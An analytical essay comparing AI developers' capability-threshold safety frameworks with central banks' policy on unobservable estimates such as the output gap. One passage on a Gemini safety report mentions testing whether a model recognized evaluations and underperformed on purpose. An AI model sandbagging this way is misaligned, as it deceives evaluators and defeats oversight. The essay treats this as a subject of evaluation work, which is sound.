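# Governing AI with thresholds on uncertain estimates of dangerous capability: what central banking teaches

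## Capability thresholds and central bank policy: the background

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The frameworks cover abilities that could contribute to very large harms, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards range from filters that block dangerous requests to security against theft of a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model.

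Developers cannot directly measure how dangerous a model is, so they infer it from tests, and they sometimes change their minds after acting on the result. Central banks have a similar problem. They set interest rates partly by the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing inflation up, and nobody has ever observed the second quantity. Economists have spent decades studying how to set policy with estimates that later turn out wrong. AI developers have a much shorter record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework for capability thresholds only in September 2023. Most of the lessons from central banking therefore rest on comparison, and they apply only to the extent that the details of the two systems match.

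### The if-then structure

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The frameworks differ a lot in length and strictness, but they share a basic form. If a model has a specified capability, the developer must have specified measures in place before going further, which may mean releasing the model, using it widely inside the company, or continuing to train it.

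To make such a sentence usable, a company has to name the capability, choose tests for it, set the level that counts, list the safeguards required at that level, and put someone in charge of deciding whether a model has reached it. Current frameworks are much firmer on some of these parts than others.

Capability thresholds are tied to what a model can do, rather than to the harm it has caused, because capability comes earlier and no developer wants to wait for a first case of severe harm before putting defenses in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It adds in a footnote that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

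Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons is an example of this if-then form. It appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. The "if" is an AI system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic then commits to maintaining or improving its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.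 Anthropic expects to meet this recommended standard at this threshold but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what happens next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in appointing the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

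Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for analysis and argument instead, which leaves a good deal to the judgment of the people doing the analysis.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The policy then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.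 An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra met this threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. An earlier assessment had found only that Astra "might" meet it, and OpenAI reached the firmer conclusion after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. By then OpenAI was already revising its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed Astra's approach to the Critical level, and put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for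 safety during training as work in progress. The latest edition of the Preparedness Framework is Version 2, from April 2025.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has more kinds of threshold. The main ones are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Some of these have Tracked Capability Levels below them, for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that crosses an alert threshold may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. For such a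 model, Google recommends a grade of security for the weights that it describes as protection against non-state actors and insiders.

If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model has reached a weapons or cyber level, the company must judge that its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of an external release, and it may consider what other public models can already do. For a critical level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough where people will use it. An assessment that wrongly places a model below the levels therefore removes most of these requirements. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

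Testing is a large undertaking. For this one group of weapons, the table of contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels, further automated tests, testing by outsiders, and a section on whether the model recognized evaluations and underperformed on purpose. Economists also have trouble with their data, but not because the economy deliberately underperforms when it is measured.

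### The legal duties

Governments now require some of what developers began voluntarily. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on providers of the most capable models. Signatories must write a safety and security framework that defines and justifies tiers of risk, and give the European Commission's AI Office access to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to explain how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, imposes a similar duty to publish from January 2027. All three let developers decide how high to set the thresholds. METR (2025) based a template framework on the European and Californian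 texts, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Some companies keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main policy. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate document, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own list of risk categories, which OpenAI wrote with legal requirements in mind.

### What a central bank does

A central bank influences inflation indirectly, mainly through a short-term interest rate, roughly the rate at which commercial banks lend to each other overnight. The US Federal Reserve normally reviews its target for that rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. When the rate rises, banks charge more for business loans and mortgages, so households and firms spend less, which reduces the upward pressure on prices. The full effect on inflation takes a year or more.

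Central banks aim for low and stable inflation, and most of those in rich countries set a numerical target, usually 2 percent a year. The Federal Reserve also has a legal duty to promote maximum employment.

Because the instrument works slowly, a central bank that waited for inflation to appear would always act too late. It needs some sign of where inflation is heading, and the standard one is the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its potential, or what it can sustain. When output is above potential, firms run short of workers and capacity, and they bid up wages and prices. When output is below potential, idle workers and machines hold prices down. Economists use the natural rate of unemployment, the rate consistent with stable inflation, in the same way. Unemployment below that rate is a sign that inflation may rise.

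A central bank judges the effect of its policy against a second unobserved number, the natural rate of interest. This is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) at which policy neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. If the real rate is 1 percent, policy is stimulating the economy if the natural rate is 2 percent, but restraining it if the natural rate is zero. A central banker can therefore know the policy rate to the hundredth of a point and still be unsure whether it is stimulating or restraining the economy.

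Many central banks help set how much capital commercial banks must hold, which is another decision of this type. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the international rules known as Basel III, regulators can require extra capital when the ratio of lending to the size of the economy rises far above its long-run trend, which is also an estimate.

### The Taylor rule

In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, proposed a formula that ties inflation, the output gap and the natural rate of interest to a setting of the policy rate:

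i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2

Here i is the interest rate that the central bank should set, in percent, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap, as a percentage of potential output. When y = 1, the economy is producing 1 percent more than it can sustain. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the natural rate of interest that Taylor assumed. Economists call a formula like this a policy rule.

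If inflation is 3 percent and output is 1 percent above potential, the rule gives 3 + 0.5(3 − 2) + 0.5(1) + 2 = 6 percent. With inflation on target and no output gap, it gives 4 percent, which is 2 percent after inflation, equal to the natural rate. Inflation enters the formula twice, so an extra point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points. If the policy rate rose by less than one point, the real rate would fall and push inflation higher.

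Taylor showed that the formula matched the Federal Reserve's decisions between 1987 and 1992 fairly closely. No major central bank uses it mechanically, but it has lasted as a benchmark, partly because it makes clear what a policymaker has to know.

Nobody knows two of the rule's inputs, potential output and the natural rate of interest. If inflation is still 3 percent but the estimate of potential output was too low, and the economy is actually 1 percent below potential, the rule gives 5 percent. If the natural rate is also 1 percent rather than 2, the rule gives 4 percent. The right setting has fallen from 6 percent to 4, although inflation, which the bank can measure, has not changed.

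### A comparison with two unknowns

If c is a model's capability and T is the threshold, a framework's rule is to apply the stronger safeguards when c ≥ T. This is cruder than Taylor's rule, in which a one-point error in the output gap moves the recommended interest rate by half a point, whatever the state of the economy. An error in c makes no difference when the model is far from T, but near T a very small error can switch a whole package of safeguards on or off.

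The developer has only an estimate of c, based on tests of varying quality and sometimes on forecasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met in November 2026 because of what it expects from future models. An estimate that is too high produces a false alarm, and the company adds safeguards that the model does not yet need. The 20 percent computing overhead that Constantin reported gives some idea of how much computing monitoring alone can take. If the estimate is too low, the result is a miss, in which the company releases a dangerous model with only the safeguards meant for a harmless one.

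The threshold T is hardly more certain. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, pointed out that this could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI, and nobody can observe how a would-be attacker would have fared under either baseline. Even a clear threshold would be a guess at where severe harm becomes much more likely.

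Central bankers also have to act on uncertain estimates. One of these is the output gap, the difference between actual output, which statisticians keep revising for years, and potential output, which can only be estimated. Central bankers cannot wait for the numbers to settle, because leaving the interest rate alone is also a decision. Similarly, a developer with a finished model and an ambiguous test result has to decide what to do with the model. The question is how to act on a threshold when nobody knows exactly where the model stands or where the threshold should be.

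## What is being estimated: hidden quantities and the signs used to infer them

Last quarter's output is uncertain only because the records are incomplete. The sales and wage payments all took place, and a statistical office with every tax record and unlimited time could add them up. Potential output is uncertain because it is what the economy could have produced under conditions that did not hold, so even complete records would not contain it. Economists call this a latent quantity, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and they have to infer it from the things it affects. Psychologists have the same difficulty with stress and attitudes, two of the examples in Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, a guide to statistical methods. They infer the trait from answers to a questionnaire.

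Better data can correct a mismeasured number. But a latent quantity has to be inferred from visible ones, so two economists with the same perfect data can still disagree about it if they assume different links between the two. AI developers deal with both kinds of number. A model's score on a fixed set of 100 questions is a measurement, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the test. How much the same model could help someone make a weapon is a latent quantity.

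### How economists infer a natural rate

The simplest method fits on one graph. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, plotted the US unemployment rate in each year against the change in inflation in the following year, for 1962 to 1995, and drew the best straight line through the points:

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × unemployment rate

The line predicts no change in inflation when unemployment is 2.73 / 0.44, or 6.2 percent, which is the estimate of the natural rate. The line clearly slopes downward, so low unemployment goes with rising inflation. But the points scatter widely around it, and a slightly different line would cross zero at a different unemployment rate.

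To find out how far the crossing point could move, the three economists used a fuller version of the equation that included past inflation, shocks to food and energy prices, and a natural rate that could change over the decades. They tested a range of candidate values for the natural rate and kept those they could not reject at the 5 percent level. For the natural rate at the time of writing, these values ran from 4.3 to 7.3 percent. Experts were arguing over whether the rate was 5.6, 5.7 or 5.8 percent, but the interval was too wide to show even whether actual unemployment, at about 5.6 percent, was above or below the natural rate.

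Other measures of inflation gave narrower intervals, but the narrowest, for early 1994, still ran from 4.8 to 6.6 percent. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1996), in *How Precise are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, had already found that the estimates were imprecise whether they modeled the natural rate as constant, slowly changing, randomly drifting or dependent on the labor market.

Economists usually estimate the natural rate of interest with a more complex method, a state-space model, which has two sets of equations. One set describes how the hidden quantities move over time, and the other links them to data. The best-known examples are the Laubach-Williams model of 2003, built for the United States, and the Holston-Laubach-Williams model, which extends it to other economies.

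*Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2023) describes a version in which potential output grows each quarter at a trend rate that itself drifts. The natural rate of interest is r* = c·g + z, where g is trend growth, c is a number estimated from the data, and z is everything else that affects the natural rate. Two more equations connect these quantities to what statisticians measure. In one, the output gap depends on its own past values and on how far the real interest rate has been from r*. In the other, inflation depends on past inflation and the output gap.

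A procedure called the Kalman filter then works through the data quarter by quarter. It predicts output and inflation from the current estimates, compares the prediction with what happened, and corrects the estimates by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed − predicted)

Suppose the estimate of r* is 1 percent, output is 0.5 percent higher than predicted, and K is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05 percent. The real filter updates several hidden quantities at once, so the same surprise may also raise the estimate of potential output. How much each estimate changes depends on the model's assumptions about which quantities move a lot and which move slowly.

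Those assumptions can fail. The original model assumed that shocks to the economy were unrelated from one quarter to the next and followed the same bell curve in every period. In the second quarter of 2020, the errors in the US and Canadian output equations were 9 to 10 times the size that normally marks an outlier, and in the euro area 17 times. Holston and colleagues had to allow for larger shocks during the pandemic and add a temporary COVID effect on supply. They stopped publishing an estimate for the United Kingdom because newer data had weakened the link between interest rates and the output gap on which the method relies. Closely related models can also give different estimates. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* reported in March 2025 that the US natural rate had risen since 2019 by a quarter of a percentage point according to one of the two models and by half a point according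 to the other.

### How testers infer a model's ability

The counterpart for AI comes from educational testing. Item response theory is a family of statistical models in which the chance of solving a task depends on the ability of whoever attempts it and the difficulty of the task. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is ability and β is difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent.

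An AI model with ability 1 solves a task of difficulty 0 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73 and a task of difficulty 2 with probability 0.27. A tester doesn't know the model's ability and has to infer it from the results. If the model solves the easier task and fails the harder one, an ability of 1 makes that pair of results most likely, with probability 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. But an ability of 0 or 2 gives a probability of 0.44, so both remain quite plausible.

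If the model solves both tasks, there is no best estimate of its ability, because a higher assumed ability always fits the results better. The tester has learned a lower limit but no upper one. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever a test becomes too easy. In a toy calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, one hypothetical score gives an estimated ability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent gives 176, give or take 4. This is a problem for capability thresholds because the models closest to them are also the ones for which the most tests are too easy.

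Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar model to combine 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Rasch formula, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The inputs are average scores on whole benchmarks, whereas the Rasch model uses success or failure on single tasks. The choice seems to matter little for rankings, because *Messier* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to individual tasks and ranked AI models in nearly the same order as Epoch's index.

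Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks to a single scale, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so somebody has to fix the scale by convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

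The natural rate of interest is a percentage, so economists can subtract it from the actual rate. A capability index value of 150 has no equivalent quantity to compare it with. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. The time horizon is easier to interpret, but a task that takes a person eight hours can be harmless or dangerous. Neither scale shows the level at which severe harm becomes likely.

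### Whether dangerous capability is one quantity

Item response theory, in its usual form, assumes that a single ability explains a model's results. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. With it, they predict most benchmark scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

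*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) used four abilities instead of a single number: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. This predicted held-back scores much better. But only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Holston and colleagues similarly assume that the natural rate drifts slowly. In both cases, the assumption affects the estimates most where the data are weakest.

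Dangerous capability is even less of a single quantity than general ability, because it also depends on the user's skill, the tools available and the effort spent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes companies' thresholds for often not specifying whether the user is a novice or an expert. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Across the models tested, raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million had improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. A model that fails every attempt at one budget may therefore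 succeed at a larger one, so its capability can only be defined for a stated budget. Testers are also partly measuring elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.

Then there is what the user could have done anyway. For a given user, the help that matters is

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 percent and a trained specialist's from 20 to 25 percent. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the specialist's by a quarter, but the specialist gains more in percentage points (5, compared with 0.9). Which change is more dangerous depends on how many novices and specialists would try, which no test of the model can measure.

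The choice of baseline is also unsettled. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that "without the model" could mean a world with no AI, with today's AI, or with the AI that competitors are about to release. If every company used the last baseline, each could justify a reckless release by citing the reckless releases it expected from the others. Jackson and colleagues add that comparing each new model with its predecessors can make a steadily growing danger look normal, because no single step is large.

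The capability c and threshold T in a framework are therefore shorthand. There is one c for each combination of user, tools, effort and baseline, and a usable threshold has to specify which combination it applies to.

### Placing the threshold

As with the output gap, an error in either c or T carries over to the distance between them. Suppose both are on one scale, with typical errors of 3 points in c and 4 in T. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Most of the effort in AI evaluation goes into estimating c, but in this example removing all the error in c through perfect testing would only reduce the typical error in the distance from 5 points to 4.

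In practice, c and T start out on different scales, so one has to be converted into the other. Testers measure capability in test results, while the threshold depends on deaths or dollars. Output and potential output, by contrast, are both amounts of goods and services. T can also change while the model stays the same because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, risk depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared.

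Koessler and colleagues propose three steps for converting a limit on risk into a capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, as aviation authorities do when they limit certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. It then models how a capability could lead to harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

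Anterola and colleagues give the middle step a formula. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. An invented case shows how this gives a threshold. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, each success costs $50 million, 2 percent succeed without AI, and society will accept $1 billion a year of added harm. If every attempt succeeded, the cost would be $5 billion, so the limit is reached when AI raises the success rate by 20 points, to 22 percent. A developer would then look for the test result that corresponds to 22 percent. But if there are really 400 attempts a year, the limit is reached at 7 percent, and a threshold set at 22 is far too high. Nothing about the model has changed.

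For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that open public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. This figure is proportional to the starting estimate, so that range alone puts it anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Most of the other inputs are the authors' own judgments, which they call "author-calibrated priors", including how the total divides among kinds of attack and how much each form of restricted access reduces misuse. They also set the help that AI gives to defenders at zero. They acknowledge all this and claim only that unrestricted access would add more than $1 billion a year anywhere in the range, but whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough depends on these judgments.

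They do not derive their recommended threshold for cyberattacks from this calculation. The lowest level applies once a model completes the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the exact method they specify, any success gives a positive lower end. A single success in 10 attempts, for example, gives about 0.25 percent. In effect, one success is enough, which may be a sensible rule but does not protect against a fluke.

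They conclude that nobody can set a number for biological weapons yet. An attacker has to complete a series of stages, from planning and obtaining materials to production and release, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If three stages have chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the overall chance is 0.005. A model that makes the first stage certain doubles this to 0.01, which is still only 1 percent. That model would meet a threshold of doubling the chance of success but not one of adding 5 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues favor measuring absolute increases because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. Anterola and colleagues use a doubling as their example of a future trigger, but would count it only if the model helps with the practical stages, where attackers are most likely to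 fail. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates that such a rule needs.

Jackson and colleagues would replace the single formula with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it. The variables might include the quality of AI-written malicious code, the attacker's skill and the strength of the target's defenses. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Where data are scarce, the network starts from expert opinion, treated as a certain number of past cases. For example, if experts put the success rate at 20 percent and their opinion counts as 10 cases, it contributes 2 successes. If researchers then observe 5 successes in 10 real attacks, the combined estimate is (2 + 5) / 20 = 35 percent.

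This is a good way to keep track of uncertainty, and it gives a probability of crossing a threshold, whereas most frameworks give only a yes or no, but it does not supply the missing facts. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no dataset exists against which to check a network of this kind, and that how much risk people should tolerate is a question for society that cannot be answered with statistics.

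### The missing feedback

A central bank that gets a natural rate wrong eventually finds out. Suppose it lets unemployment fall to 4.5 percent, believing that this is safe, when the true limit is 5.5 percent. Estimates by Staiger and colleagues imply that inflation will be 0.9 points higher after one year and 1.5 points higher after two than if unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent. The bank's forecast error then enters its next round of estimates through the "observed minus predicted" term in the Kalman filter.

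Between 1963 and 1995 there were nine years in which US inflation barely changed, and unemployment in the years before them had ranged from 3.8 to 7.5 percent. One year of stable inflation is therefore weak evidence about the natural rate. But new figures arrive every quarter, and a large error in the estimate becomes apparent within a few years.

Catastrophic harm from AI would give no such regular signal. If a model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. If the annual chance is ten times smaller, the probability is about 99 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about which rate is correct. Even at the higher rate, it would take about 300 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one catastrophe, and developers replace their models within months. A year without a catastrophe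 is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to cause harm with it, so a company that raised a false alarm may never learn that it did.

The biggest difference between the two fields is that central banks can check their predictions against outcomes, and this limits what AI developers can borrow from them. The Kalman filter works because new prediction errors keep arriving. In biology, according to Anterola and colleagues, there are no observations of any of the three terms in the harm formula, so experts can refine their estimates but cannot check them against outcomes.

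Reports of actual misuse fill part of the gap, mainly in cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues recount two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organizations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a state-sponsored spying campaign. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a risk model by giving it only the information available before such incidents and checking whether it predicts them. Incident reports are the closest thing AI has to an inflation figure. But a developer sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and a list of successful attacks omits failed attempts. The cases also involve harms well below the catastrophic level, so someone still has to extrapolate from frequent small attacks to rare large ones.

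In human trials, researchers give some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do. A trial can show that an estimate of uplift was wrong without anyone coming to harm, which makes it the better check on c. It is a weaker check on T because researchers must replace the dangerous steps with harmless ones, and because the participants are volunteers working on an assigned task. Their performance cannot show how many people outside the laboratory would attempt the real thing. That number, N, matters as much in the harm formula as P does.

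## How central banks' estimates were revised, and what followed

A central bank eventually learns from inflation that its estimates were wrong, but for a long time economists did not check what those estimates had been when policy was set. For example, they put the latest figures for 1974 into a policy rule and judged the Federal Reserve of 1974 by the result, although nobody there had seen those figures.

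A fair judgment needs the right vintage, meaning the data as they stood on a given date. St. Louis Fed (2001) compares such data to photographs, and describes a collection by the economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark with vintages going back to November 1965. If y(t|s) is the output gap in quarter t as estimated in quarter s, then y(t|t) is the real-time estimate, and

revision = y(t|later) − y(t|t)

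If economists estimate an output gap at −3 percent at the time and at −1 percent ten years later, the revision is +2 points. The first estimate often comes a quarter late because the output figures do.

### The Taylor rule without hindsight

Taylor's formula matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 when he used data from the beginning of 1993. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, worked out what the same formula would have given in each of those quarters. The *American Economic Review* published a version of the paper in 2001. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, took the inflation and output forecasts from the Greenbook, a briefing that the Board's staff wrote before each policy meeting, and combined them with an estimate of potential output that the Federal Reserve kept at the time. Multiplied out, the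 rule is

i = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

The rule gave an interest rate 0.96 points higher on average with data from late 1994 than with the real-time data, and 1.99 points higher in the quarter with the largest difference. Revisions raised the average gap from −1.25 to −0.23 percent, which added 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51 points to the average rate. They also raised average inflation from 3.46 to 3.76 percent, which added 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 points.

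The rule also matched actual policy less closely when calculated with real-time data. Even after allowing for the constant difference between them, the rule's rate and the actual rate typically differed by 0.68 percentage points. The actual rate typically changed by only 0.54 points from one quarter to the next, so always predicting no change would have been more accurate than using the rule with the staff's confidential forecasts.

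Revised data also led observers to misread the Federal Reserve's policy in 1992. On those data, the Fed had set its interest rate below the level the rule prescribed, which observers explained as a sensible response to strains in the financial system. On the data available at the time, the rate was above that level throughout the year, so there was no such gap to explain. The recovery had looked much weaker at the time than it did later. The recession had ended in March 1991, but the committee that dates US recessions did not announce this until December 1992.

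### How large the revisions were

One rule over six years is a small sample. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001), Orphanides and van Norden compared eight methods of splitting US output into a trend and a gap. For every quarter from 1966 to 1997, they used each method to make one estimate with the data available in that quarter and another with the data available in early 2000.

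| Method | How it finds the trend | Typical revision (points) | Revision relative to the gap | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One straight line | 5.12 | 1.32 | 49% |
| Breaking | A line that bends in 1973 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Quadratic | A simple curve | 2.91 | 1.07 | 35% |
| Hodrick-Prescott | A flexible smooth curve | 1.83 | 1.11 | 41% |
| Watson | Drifting trend, constant average growth | 2.78 | 1.17 | 42% |
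| Kuttner | Watson plus inflation | 3.97 | 1.09 | 49% |
| Harvey-Clark | Drifting trend, drifting growth | 1.82 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets | Harvey-Clark plus inflation | 2.17 | 1.11 | 41% |

The fourth column divides the typical revision by the typical variation in the final gap, so a value of 1 means that the error was as large as what the economists were trying to measure. Six of the eight methods were above 1. In the last column, a coin toss would score 50 percent. The breaking trend did best, but it had an advantage because Orphanides and van Norden specified where the bend was. They did so only from 1977 on, the earliest date at which they thought an economist could reasonably have known.

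The Federal Reserve staff's own estimates, which include a good deal of judgment, did no better than mechanical formulas in the 1980s and early 1990s, with a ratio of 1.16.

The errors also lasted. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the method. At 0.9, an error of 2 points today leaves an expected error of 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.3 points a year later. A central bank therefore cannot count on its mistakes averaging out over a few meetings. The errors were worst around the peaks of business cycles, when the risk of inflation is highest. Real-time estimates of the gap from all eight methods were too low at these peaks, seven of them by more than 1.5 points on average.

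These figures are a lower limit on the true error, since the "final" estimate is itself an estimate. The margins of error that came with the estimates were not very reliable either. Kuttner's model implied a typical revision of 1.3 points, a third of the actual size. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, a study of the euro area, likewise found that the stated uncertainty could be as unreliable as the estimates.

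### Why better data would not have cured the error

An estimate of the output gap can change because statisticians correct the output figures, economists re-estimate the model's parameters, or later events change how an earlier quarter looks. Orphanides and van Norden separated these causes by changing one thing at a time. They started with the real-time estimate and replaced the original data with the corrected data, still stopping at the quarter in question, so any change at this step came from data revision alone. Next, they used parameters estimated from the whole period, but the model still used output figures only up to that quarter to estimate the gap. Finally, they let the model use the later quarters too.

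For the Hodrick-Prescott method, which has no parameters to estimate, correcting the data typically changed the estimated output gap by 0.66 points, and adding the later quarters typically changed it by 1.60. So even if the output figures had been perfect from the start, the typical revision would have fallen only from 1.83 points to 1.60, which is nearly as large as the gap's own typical variation of 1.65.

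This is the end-of-sample problem. Suppose output in five successive years is 100, 102, 104, 106 and 104, and every figure is exactly right. An economist estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the five points. In the fifth year the trend is 105.6, so the estimated gap is −1.6.

Suppose output recovers to 110 and then 112 over the next two years. The line through all seven points then stands at 107.3 in the fifth year, and the gap for that year becomes −3.3. The fall was a temporary slump, and a deeper one than first estimated. If output instead stays at 104 in both years, the line stands at 104.0 in the fifth year and the gap is zero, because the fall was the start of slower growth. The first estimate of −1.6 lay between these two results and was wrong in both cases, even though none of the output figures had been corrected.

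An economist estimating a point in the middle of a data series can use the data from before and after it. At the end of the series, where all policy decisions are made, only past data are available. Grigoli, Herman and colleagues (2015), in *Is it possible to set monetary policy in real time?*, urge policymakers to adjust faster to changes in trend growth. Faster adjustment would have helped in the stagnation case, but it would have made the first estimate worse in the recovery case.

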